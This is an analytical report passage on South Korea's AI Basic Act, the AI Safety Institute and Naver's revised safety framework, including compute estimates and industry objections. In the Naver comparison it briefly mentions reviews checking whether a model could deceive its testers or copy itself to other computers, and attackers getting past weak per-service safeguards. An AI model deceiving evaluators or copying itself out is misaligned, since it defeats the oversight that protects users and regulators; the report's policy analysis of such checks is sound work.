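One of Nvidia's B200 chips can realistically perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second during training. A thousand of them perform 10¹⁸ per second, so they would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach a total of 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold were instead a speed of 10²⁶ operations per second, a developer would need 100 billion such chips, and the law could never apply to anyone.

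### How far Korean models are below the threshold

Researchers usually estimate training compute, C, with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6.

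LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, as the "A37B" in its full name indicates. If LG trained it on 20 trillion tokens, a generous assumption, the compute was:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

The threshold is more than 22 times higher. The exact amount of data hardly affects the conclusion, because LG would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. The first K-EXAONE had less than a third as many total parameters and was almost certainly further below the threshold.

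The same calculation gives a similar result for Naver's HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, but a very different one for the 500-billion-parameter model that Naver Cloud was working on in June 2026.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Compute with 20 trillion tokens | Share of the threshold | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 32 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 4% | About 520 trillion |
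| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 37 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4% | About 450 trillion |
| Naver's larger model, if it uses every parameter | 500 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 60% | About 33 trillion |

The last row is an upper estimate because very large models usually use only a small part of their parameters for each token, as LG's does. If Naver's model uses a tenth of its parameters per token, the compute falls to 6% of the threshold.

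Fine-tuning adds to these totals, since the ministry's draft notice counts "any training-related computation", including data preparation. But K-EXAONE 2.0 would exceed the threshold only if LG had used more than 20 times as much compute on this additional work as on the main training.

A Korean model could reach 10²⁶ quite soon, though. The government wants to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips for the large project it plans to start in 2027. Even at the speed assumed above for a B200, that many chips would reach 10²⁶ in less than four months. The first Korean developer with duties under Article 32 may therefore be one whose chips the government supplied.

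### Which models the government thinks Article 32 covers

Two days before the Act took effect, the science ministry briefed reporters in Seoul. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria for high-performance AI.

The estimates above support this statement for Korean models, but it may well be out of date for foreign ones, because it is more than ten months old and the largest developers keep increasing their training compute. The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users in Korea, so an American company could be the first to have duties under Article 32.

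The threshold is also a poor measure of how dangerous Korean models are. The first K-EXAONE, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 all showed notably higher risk in the ROK-FORTRESS tests, but their developers could release them without any duty under Article 32.

### What Article 32 requires

A developer of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

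The July draft notice gives deadlines for reporting incidents. Suppose a model above the threshold works as an agent in a hospital and mixes up two patients' records, and one of them receives the wrong medicine. The company has to send the ministry three reports:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it reports that it has happened.
2. Within 7 days of that report, it describes its initial response.
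3. Within 15 days, it reports the cause, the scale of the harm, what it has done to remove the remaining risk, and how it will prevent a repetition.

An earlier draft, from September 2025, allowed seven days for reporting a serious incident. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the draft also required a company to submit general safety results three months after confirming that the duties applied to it, one month after any important change or new risk, and otherwise once a year.

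All of these documents go to the ministry. Article 32 does not require a company to publish them, so the public might never learn what a developer had found. The Seoul Commitments are stricter about disclosure, because Naver and Samsung promised to publish a framework and report on how they carry it out. The ministry would probably learn more from a confidential report than the public would from a company's website, but researchers and journalists could not check the report.

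Article 32 also sets no level of risk at which a company must stop developing or releasing a model. The company has to reduce the risks it finds, but not to any stated level. It could assess a model honestly, add some safeguards, report everything on time and still release the model with a serious danger remaining.

The draft's definition of an incident also does not clearly cover misuse. It covers cases where a risk becomes real, or serious harm to public safety arises, because of "a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". If a user talks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the model may have worked as usual. Misuse is one of the main reasons for having a frontier safety framework, so the final notice should cover it explicitly.

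### Industry's objections to the draft notice

BSA considers the reporting rules' definition of risk too vague, because fundamental rights under South Korea's constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation as well as physical safety. It also wants longer deadlines and a duty to report that begins only when a company has confirmed an incident. For comparison, California allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

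The 24-hour deadline seems reasonable if the first report only has to contain basic facts. The 15-day deadline for a full explanation is harder to defend, since finding out why a large model behaved in a certain way can take much longer. BSA's most convincing argument is that the rules could discourage careful assessment. If a company must report every risk that later becomes real, it has a reason to look for fewer risks. A specific list of reportable harms would reduce that incentive.

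BSA also objects to the rule on modified models. Under the draft, a company whose "substantial modification" brings an AI within Article 32 takes on the full set of duties. For example, a Korean company might download a foreign open-weight model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and use another 5 × 10²⁴ to train it further for Korean users. The total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶, and the Korean company may have to answer for risks from the original training, although it never saw the training data or the original test results.

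BSA wants the second company to be responsible only for risks from its own changes. That would be fairer, but nobody would have a legal duty to examine the rest of the model, because the original developer stayed below the threshold. It might be better to have the second company test the finished model for dangerous capabilities, which it can do without knowing how the first company trained the original.

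### The transparency duties

Article 31 affects all four companies most directly, because they all develop generative AI. A company that offers a generative AI product has to tell users in advance that the product uses AI. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that a company could do this through its terms and conditions or the user interface, among other ways. Naver, for instance, could place a notice in its AI Tab before a user's first question.

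The company must also label what the AI produces. According to the US Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a logo or a pop-up may be enough for content that stays inside a chatbot or a game, but the ministry expects a clearer label on content that users can download or share.

Kakao, for example, adds the invisible watermark SynthID to some of its users' videos. The watermark would not be enough by itself, because under the ministry's guidelines a company that uses an invisible mark must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The rules are stricter for content that people could mistake for reality, which requires a clear notice.

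Many companies find these rules confusing. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk for the Act had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI. Some of the confusion is about who has to add the label. Other companies build LG's open-weight models into their own services, and LG can't control how those services display results. A legal expert told 조 that it would be more efficient to make the model's developer responsible for invisible marks, since the developer has the technical means to add them.

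Labels are useful against deception but do very little about severe risks, because instructions for a cyberattack work just as well when they are correctly labelled.

### When a use counts as high-impact

The safety duties in Articles 33 to 35 depend on how people use an AI system, so even a small model can fall under them. The Act covers these areas:

- energy supply and drinking water
- health care and medical devices
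- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- hiring, loan screening and similar decisions about people's rights and duties
- transport systems
- decisions by public bodies about public services
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add other areas by decree, according to CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

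Under the ministry's guidelines, AI used in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if its effect on people is also serious, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). A company has to consider how severe the possible harm is, how many people it could affect, how often it might occur, and how much a human really takes part in the decision.

Suppose Samsung uses one AI tool to correct spelling in job applications and another to score and rank the applicants. Both tools are part of hiring, but the spelling tool barely affects anyone's chances and would probably not qualify. The ranking tool could effectively decide who gets an interview. Samsung could reply that a manager makes the final decision, but Lee Keun-woo warns that this defence is weak if the manager simply accepts the ranking.

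Article 33 requires a company to check whether its AI system is high-impact before offering the product. The company may ask the science minister to confirm the result, but it has to make its own assessment first. Lee Keun-woo advises companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove that they checked.

If the system qualifies, Article 34 requires a plan for managing its risks, an explanation of its results and main criteria, measures to protect users, and human supervision. The company must also keep records, for five years under the September 2025 draft. Article 35 requires the company only to make efforts to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it in a product, not to complete the assessment.

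For LG, a model that helps doctors find tumours would be the clearest case. LG would have to explain, as far as technically possible, how the model reaches its results, provide a summary of the training data, and make sure a doctor can overrule the model. LG's review of every research project already covers some of these requirements, and LG has been adapting the review partly because of the Act.

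Unlike Article 32, these rules require a company to publish the main contents of its risk management, explanation and user protection plans on its website, with contact details for the person in charge. It may leave out trade secrets. South Korean law would therefore require more public disclosure about a small model that ranks job applicants than about a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs.

### Uncertainty about high-impact AI

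In January officials told reporters that no service in South Korea yet counted as high-impact. Jie's report describes the category as fully automated systems in critical sectors, where their decisions could seriously affect people. Officials thought cars that can drive themselves in most situations could qualify later.

This reading is much narrower than Lee Keun-woo's explanation of the guidelines, in which human involvement is only one of several factors. If the narrow reading prevails, a company could probably avoid the duties by having an employee approve each decision, and the four companies may have no duties under Article 34. If the broader reading prevails, any of them could have duties just because of how it hires.

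The Act may also not cover AI that a company builds for its own use, because it applies to companies that "provide" AI, or products and services that use it. At a forum in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that screens loans with its own AI. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so need not even tell applicants about the system. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that Kang wants the law to rule out this interpretation, because applicants who don't know about the AI can't challenge its decision. Samsung could make the same argument about its ranking tool.

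The Act is also hard to apply to AI agents. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the forum that the Act does not sufficiently address how developers and operators share responsibility or how victims get compensation. If an agent takes ten steps in a few seconds and one of them causes harm, people need a record of its steps to find out who was at fault. Kakao's planned rules for agents would help by limiting in advance what an agent may do, but the Act does not require such rules.

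### Enforcement

The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. It can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley. No safety framework provides this power, because a framework leaves the decision to the company. But the government would normally use the power on a service that is already running. It could not recall an open-weight model such as K-EXAONE 2.0 once people had downloaded it.

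The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Cooley lists the violations that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea when a foreign company is required to, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. Failing to assess a model's risks under Article 32 is not on the list. The ministry could fine a company for that only if the company refused an order to do the assessment.

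Such a fine is too small to influence a large company's decision about a release. Lee compares it with the €35 million maximum under the EU's AI Act, which is roughly 2,000 times as much. A public order from the ministry would probably worry Naver or Samsung more than the fine, because it could damage their reputations and delay a product.

The government announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it generally does not investigate or fine companies. The US Commercial Service notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Lee Keun-woo emphasises that the duties already apply, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law even if it goes unpunished.

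The grace period could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Officials initially said they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions, and in late October 2026 it still had no fixed end date. Lee opposes an extension and suggests phasing in the penalties, as the EU has done. An extension seems quite likely, because the ministry would struggle to fine companies for breaching notices it has not finished.

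### Requests from industry and bills in parliament

In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of experts from universities, industry and civil society to suggest improvements to the Act. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still a suitable criterion, whether the duties should apply to models or to whole systems, and who should have to comply.

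Industry groups disagree on what should happen in the meantime. In August, BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice on high-performance AI until the working group has finished, so that companies do not prepare for rules that may soon change. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, a business association, asked the ministry to finish the notices quickly because companies do not know what to prepare.

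That was one of the federation's 19 requests. The federation also asked the ministry to exempt AI that companies use only internally, unless it is high-impact. It further asked that a company that turns an ordinary AI into a high-impact one be responsible for the resulting risks. This change would help LG, since other developers can adapt its open-weight models for hiring or medicine without telling LG.

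The federation wants to replace publication of the high-impact plans with a duty to give the information to the companies that use the AI. At present, developers only have to make an effort to provide it. The ministry could easily require both. Companies using the AI need more detail than a public website can contain, but the published plans are the only safety documents that the Act makes available to the public.

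Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). On 7 August, seven were with the responsible committee and two were still open for public comment.

Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced the most important bill for frontier safety on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the current Act lacks an adequate system for managing such models or responding to the cyber threats they create.

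This could close the largest gap in the Act. If tests showed that a model like K-EXAONE 2.0 could give real help with attacks on power stations, the state could designate it even though LG had used only about 4% of the threshold compute. However, the bill's value would depend on how the state chose models and what it could require of them. Designating an open-weight model only after its release would be too late. A government could also use a vague security standard to restrict a company for other reasons, so the criteria should be specific and public.

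Two of the other bills would affect the four companies' products:

- Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed that companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.
- Kim Woo-young, also of the Democratic Party, proposed an exemption from labelling when AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours. This would make the law easier to follow for Samsung, whose phones are full of such functions.

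The changes that have already become law mainly promote AI. The amendment that took full effect in July 2026 encourages public bodies to adopt AI and supports groups with poor access to it. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) mentions job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region among these groups.

### The AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, and Article 12 of the Act now gives it a legal basis. It studies risks, develops tests and evaluates models. It cannot approve a model or stop its release. Its head, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that the institute provides evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or limit its functions.

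The institute's tests cover several severe risks missing from Samsung's framework. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports that the institute tests new Korean and foreign models for potentially dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous agent behaviour. Kim also spoke of evaluating AI that helps people make dangerous chemicals, and AI that makes teenagers addicted, which needs quite different expertise.

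Kim wants the institute to do more than grade a model's answers. In a cyberattack test, for example, the institute should put the model in a simulated network, as well as giving it separate security puzzles, and watch whether it can find a weakness, enter a system and reach its target. This is more expensive because each test takes longer and testers must repeat it many times.

The institute has worked with the four companies to different degrees. It evaluated the safety of the models in the sovereign programme, where LG has competed from the beginning, and took part in an assessment at Kakao before the company put an AI system into use. ROK-FORTRESS, the institute's joint study with Scale AI, still provides the clearest public results on models from Naver, Kakao and LG. The institute does not appear to have published a separate safety report on any of the sovereign models. Such reports would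 be a useful check on the companies' own scores.

The institute's main weakness is that it has no right to test a model before release. Kim said that companies don't simply invite it to evaluate their models, and wants to secure access through diplomacy and law. Until then, a developer can choose which models the institute sees, and when. The institute has some access by agreement. *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대* (김, 2026) reports that it signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 on safety in high-risk areas.

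Article 32 does not fill this gap, since it requires developers to report to the ministry but not to hand over their models. A right to test any model above a certain capability before its release would probably do more for safety than another report. Naver and Samsung could also allow such testing voluntarily, since both promised in Seoul to consider the results of evaluations by their home government.

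Kim has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could try out risky models without endangering other systems. The institute would supply the hardware and testing tools. It also plans to open a website, possibly in early 2027, where people can report harm from AI. Since 12 November, 80 volunteers have been reporting errors and dangerous behaviour, which the institute checks and passes on to the companies.

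In July 2026 the institute announced a form of help more relevant to frontier safety, a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (인공지능안전연구소, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*, 2026). The code has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risks. A Korean company offering a very large model in Europe may therefore face stricter expectations there than under Article 32 at home.

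Money will limit what the institute can do. The science ministry's planned 2027 budget of 9.4 trillion won included more than 6 trillion for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion for safety and trust, according to 박 (2026), *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Some gap is natural because chips cost far more than researchers, but the tests Kim wants also need a lot of computing, and a ratio of 224 to 1 leaves little money for them.

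The ministry is also writing a national master plan for AI safety, with advice from about 25 representatives of Korean and foreign companies, public bodies and experts. 김 (2026) reported in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* that the ministry aimed to complete the plan in December 2026.

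## Naver's second framework, July 2026

Naver rewrote its safety framework partly because of the AI Basic Act. The new version, ASF 2.0, is dated 7 July 2026, and Naver presented it the next day at a forum on AI safety in Seoul. It covers the harms that Naver's services could cause, including many ordinary ones left out of the first framework, which dealt with loss of control and misuse. But ASF 2.0 has no review for loss of control, and it does not name any case in which Naver must withhold a dangerous system.

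### Naver's reasons for the change

Naver's strategy is now to add AI to the products people already use, which it calls On-Service AI. By July 2026 it had launched AI Briefing, AI Shopping Agent and AI Tab, and it planned more agents for particular fields. AI Tab is a conversational search service that also helps with bookings and purchases. ZDNet Korea reported in mid-July that Naver had opened AI Tab to all users on 26 June and that 10 million people had used it.

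One model can create different risks in different services. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) gives search, shopping and weather as examples. An invented fact about a food product could seriously harm a buyer with an allergy, while one about tomorrow's weather may only leave someone caught in the rain.

Many of Naver's services also now combine several models, some from other companies, whereas in 2024 a single large language model usually handled every request. A service that combines models can go wrong even if each model does its job well. For example, one model might find a ten-year-old web page about a medicine and another might summarise it accurately, so the user gets advice that doctors have since abandoned.

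The AI Basic Act came into force while these changes were under way, and Naver wanted its framework to keep up with the law. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) quotes Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, as saying at the launch that Naver now had to do more than make a single model safe. It also had to work out how to run services that combine many models and reach tens of millions of people.

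According to *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* (박, 2026), Naver replaced a single standard based on performance with three: context, use case and impact. The old scale for loss of control did depend on performance, but the old matrix for misuse already sorted systems by their purpose. The Korean text of 2024 also defined AI systems as including both models and services, and rated each cell of the matrix by its "AI service risk", so Naver could already assess services under the first framework. The bigger change is that Naver removed the part that concerned models.

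### Three protected groups and three values

ASF 2.0 starts with a risk taxonomy. Naver combines three groups that it wants to protect with three values, which gives nine kinds of risk. It does not give examples of them, but they could include these:

| | Life and physical safety | Economic value | Unjust discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | A health answer recommends a dangerous dose | A shopping agent orders the wrong product | A service gives older people worse advice |
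| **Members of society** | A user gets help with poisoning someone | A fraudster uses a service to write convincing messages | An answer repeats a prejudice about migrants |
| **AI service ecosystem** | Unclear | An agent wrongly tells buyers that a shop has closed | Unclear |

The second row matters because AI can hurt people who have never used it. Kim Myung-joo, head of the AI Safety Institute, made the same point about AI in general in the November interview with 김.

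The last row is harder to understand. Naver does not define the ecosystem, which presumably includes the shops, writers and other businesses that depend on its services. Its explanation of the three values mentions the ecosystem only in connection with economic value, so the other two cells in that row may exist just to complete the grid.

The three values do not include privacy, even though Naver based them on its 2021 ethics principles and lists protecting privacy and data security as one of the five. If AI Tab revealed a user's home address and a burglar used it, Naver could count the burglary as economic harm, but the leak itself has no obvious place in the taxonomy.

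The taxonomy also does not rank harms by severity. Advice that gives one user a stomach ache and instructions for poisoning a city's water both fall under life and physical safety. Naver calls the taxonomy a starting point for identifying more specific risks in each service, and adds any new risks it discovers after launch.

### The impact matrix

Naver then uses its AI Impact Assessment Matrix to decide how carefully to handle a service. Services in the areas that the AI Basic Act lists for high-impact AI, such as health care, hiring and lending, belong to a special domain. All other services belong to the general domain, which Naver divides by whether their scope of use is broad or narrow.

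| Type of service | Naver's rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Prepares suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad scope | Notable risk | Prepares suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow scope | Low risk | Sets up safety measures, then responds to problems and makes improvements after launch |

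The special domain fits the Act well. Naver promises an impact assessment before it launches a tool that ranks job applicants, whereas the Act requires only an effort to conduct one.

But using the Act's list changed which fields count as special. In 2024 Naver's example of a special field was the development of biochemical substances, which is not on the list. A model that designs molecules for drug companies might therefore fall into the general domain, and with a few hundred expert users its scope would be narrow. Naver seems to assume that a narrow service has a low impact, which would be wrong for this model. It does call a general service with a high expected impact a notable risk, so a careful reviewer could move the model up a level. Even then, Naver would only have to prepare safety measures, whereas under the first framework it would have offered the model only to authorised users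 or not released it at all.

ASF 2.0 is stricter than the 2024 framework for the least risky services. Naver must set up safety measures for them before launch, while in 2024 it could release such a system and monitor it. ASF 2.0 is much looser for the riskiest services. Three of the four cells in the 2024 matrix restricted, delayed or ruled out a release, and none of the four cells in ASF 2.0 does.

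Naver promises to use its safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its safety standards. This could prevent unsafe services from being released if the standards were high enough, but the framework does not include the standards or specify what happens to a service that fails to meet them.

### CHEC 2.0, the AI Safety Center and the board

Naver applies the taxonomy and the matrix through CHEC 2.0, an expanded version of the ethics consultation it introduced in 2022. CHEC 2.0 also covers safety and how Naver informs users about AI-generated content. It begins when a team plans a service and continues after launch.

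Naver also uses CHEC 2.0 to track how all its services use AI. If Naver learned of a flaw in one of its own models or another company's, it could quickly find every service that depended on that model.

Responsibility for these reviews has three levels. If the team behind AI Shopping Agent wanted to let it pay for purchases, for example, the team would assess the risks and choose safeguards with guidance and support from the AI Safety Center. The Center also manages safety across the company, alongside a risk management working group. The board of directors makes the final decisions through its risk management committee.

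Naver founded the AI Safety Center in March 2026. It is part of the CRO's organisation. Naver translates CRO as "chief corporate responsibility officer", though the Korean title is closer to "chief risk officer". The Future AI Center, which had this role in the 2024 framework, started with about 100 people, according to The Asia Business Daily. Unlike that center, the AI Safety Center works only on safety, and Naver promises that it will remain independent while it helps the teams. This is an improvement, although the new center does not report directly to the chief executive, as the old one did.

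The Center's power is less clear. Naver describes its work as management, support and training, and does not say that it can block a launch. The board presumably can, but ASF 2.0 does not list the findings that must reach it, which was also a weakness of the first framework. If the Center thought the shopping agent spent money too freely and the team disagreed, it is unclear whose view would prevail or whether the directors would hear about it. Naver does promise to consult independent outside experts in safety evaluations and important decisions, which might help settle such disputes.

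### How Naver reviewed AI Tab

Naver used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab from its design to its launch, according to both Lee and 박. AI Tab opened to all users 11 days before the date on ASF 2.0, so Naver was using the procedure before it published the framework. Neither report mentions a risk that the review found or a change that Naver made as a result.

On 16 September Naver issued an AI Safety Progress Report with examples of ASF 2.0 in real services, according to *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026). 이데일리 reported that Naver had divided the risks into 110 kinds and carried out 10,000 checks.

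That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a service passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 91 tests, this is 3.3%, so a service could pass every check on weapons and still give dangerous help in about three of every hundred attempts. That rate would be acceptable for mistakes about opening hours, but Naver would need far more tests for weapons. The two figures also measure only how much Naver tested, not how many checks its services passed.

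In November the auditing company LRQA certified AI Tab under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that Samsung's home appliance division also uses. 박 (2026), in *네이버 'AI탭', 경영시스템 국제표준 ISO·IEC 42001 획득*, reports that the audit covered Naver both as a producer of AI models and as a supplier of them to users. LRQA also rated CHEC 2.0 as an example of good practice. Naver uses two internal tools in these reviews, N-ARTI to identify and classify risks and N-ASET to test safety.

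The certificate is the best outside evidence that Naver has a working safety procedure. It is weaker evidence that AI Tab is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may do. Yoo Bong-seok, Naver's CRO, said the company would extend the same system to its other AI agents.

### The two versions compared

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, including models and services | AI services |
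| Risks | Loss of control and misuse | Nine combinations of protected group and value |
| Special field or domain | Biochemistry is the only example | The AI Basic Act's high-impact areas |
| Regular review for loss of control | Every three months for frontier AI | None |
| Additional review | When performance has risen sixfold | None |
| Action for the highest risk | Do not deploy the system | Assess the impact before launch and evaluate safety afterwards |
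| Working-level safety body | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board of directors | Board of directors |

Naver says it developed the new taxonomy from the misuse risks in the first framework. ASF 2.0 does not mention loss of control, and it uses the word "frontier" only to describe the older document. Its list of partners has also shifted away from frontier AI. In the 2024 framework, Naver planned to work with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with the safety of the most capable models. ASF 2.0 leaves out the forum and names the UN Global Compact, South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association.

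Naver does not appear to have stated whether the 2024 scale for loss of control still applies to its models, but there are some signs that it might. The old document was still on Naver's website in August 2026, with a promise to keep putting it into practice. Its cover names the AI Safety Center, so Naver must have updated it after March. 정 describes ASF 2.0 as covering the performance and risk level of models as well as the protection of users. ASF 2.0 applies to teams that develop models, and makes the AI Safety Center responsible for safety "from the model to the service".

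Still, the scale has probably lapsed. Naver now calls the first framework a beta version and presents ASF 2.0 as its successor. If it had wanted to keep a review every three months, it would probably have said so in the new text. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments require Naver to give public reasons for such a change. It has given good reasons for paying more attention to services, but none for ending its reviews for loss of control.

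### Health answers in AI Tab under both versions

The two frameworks lead to quite different results for the same service. Suppose AI Tab answers questions about medicines and Naver is about to switch it to a larger model.

If a parent asked AI Tab how much of a painkiller to give a small child and it recommended an adult dose, the error would not involve loss of control. Nor would it be misuse, because the parent would be using the service as Naver intended. Neither tool in the 2024 framework clearly applies to such a case, so Naver could have released the service without breaking its own rules.

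Under ASF 2.0, the wrong dose is a risk to life and physical safety. Naver's obligations depend on how it classifies the service. If it treats the answers as high-impact health care, it has to assess that impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards. If it treats AI Tab as a broad, general search service, it has to prepare safety measures, such as referring parents to a pharmacist. In both cases, Naver would also give users a way to report the mistake. ASF 2.0 does not specify whether Naver should classify a whole service or each of its functions.

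Suppose a user misuses AI Tab by asking which medicine would kill a relative without leaving a trace, and testers have found that it answers such questions. Under either framework, a sensible team would do much the same work, most likely training the model to refuse. The 2024 framework would also have required Naver to withhold the service until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Under ASF 2.0, Naver would identify a risk to members of society and prepare safety measures, but the framework leaves the launch decision open if the safeguards still fail the day before.

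The two frameworks differ most in how they treat the larger model. If Naver had used six times as much computing power to train it, and the model counted as frontier AI, the 2024 framework would have required an immediate review for loss of control. Under ASF 2.0, Naver would test AI Tab's answers, but nobody would have to check whether the new model could deceive its testers or copy itself to other computers.

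### Whether to assess services or models

ASF 2.0 seems to have caused little public debate in South Korea. The reports by Lee and 박 on the launch quote nobody from outside Naver, and no Korean expert or civil society group appears to have published a detailed response.

Naver has a good case for assessing services. Harm often depends on who uses a model and for what, and a review for catastrophic risks could easily miss a mistake like the child's dose. This approach also works when the model comes from another company, because Naver can test how its own service behaves even though it may know very little about how that company trained the model. A well-designed service can even be safer than the model inside it. If a shopping agent cannot spend more than 50,000 won without the user's approval, a bad decision by the model can cost the user at most that amount.

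However, some dangers come with a model wherever it runs. A model that can find weaknesses in computer networks can do so in a search, shopping or weather service. The weather team would probably judge its service's scope narrow and its impact low, and choose light safeguards. An attacker could then ask the weather service for help with hacking.

If ten services use the same model and an attack has an independent 5% chance of getting past each one's safeguards, the chance that it succeeds against at least one service is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Every team could accurately report a low risk while the company's overall risk was high. In reality the chances would not be independent, because an attack that works on one service is more likely to work on the others, but the attacker would still only need to get past the safeguards of the weakest service.

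The new approach also does not suit models that Naver releases without a service. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think is an open-weight model, so it has no domain or scope of use until someone builds a product with it. Nor does the approach suit military projects. On the day ASF 2.0 is dated, ZDNet Korea reported that Naver and Korea Aerospace Industries would develop AI for fighter jets and drones. Military use is not one of the Act's high-impact areas, so the project would fall outside Naver's special domain no matter how dangerous a failure could be.

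Given these objections, Naver should have kept reviewing its models as well as assessing its services. It could test each new model once for dangerous abilities and give the results to every team that uses it, which would take less work than repeating the tests for each service. For models from other companies, Naver could ask the developers for their test results.

Naver also has more reason to review its models for loss of control now than it had in 2024, because it has been working on a much larger HyperCLOVA X and plans an agent that acts for users on other companies' websites.

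The AI Safety Institute could do some of this work. According to ZDNet Korea, it decided in June to start publishing its model evaluation results, which it had kept private since opening in 2024. Naver already names the institute as a partner in ASF 2.0 and could invite it to test each new version of HyperCLOVA X before release.

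## How the Korean documents compare with those of US laboratories

Outside researchers have scored only one Korean framework, Naver's 2024 version, against those of American AI companies, and it came eleventh out of twelve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for severe risks, while none of the four main Korean companies now has such thresholds. But the American frameworks are vague in places, and all three companies have weakened earlier promises.

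### The score of Naver's first framework

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which are based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A score of 25% means the framework partly covers a subject with few details, and 75% means it covers the subject in substantial detail. The criteria are divided into four equally weighted parts.

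| | Naver | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 7% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 8% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 18% | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| Total | 10% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

Only the Canadian company Cohere scored lower than Naver, with 8%.

Naver got some credit for identifying loss of control and biochemical weapons as risks. But it did not explain why it left out nuclear and radiological weapons, the manipulation of people, and AI that automates AI research. It also had no method for working out, step by step, how a model could cause a disaster. Naver lost marks for analysis because it did not define how much risk it would accept or what result would warn of loss of control. In the treatment part, the researchers found only one specific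 safeguard against misuse, a restriction on specialised abilities in general-purpose systems, and no measures to protect a model from theft.

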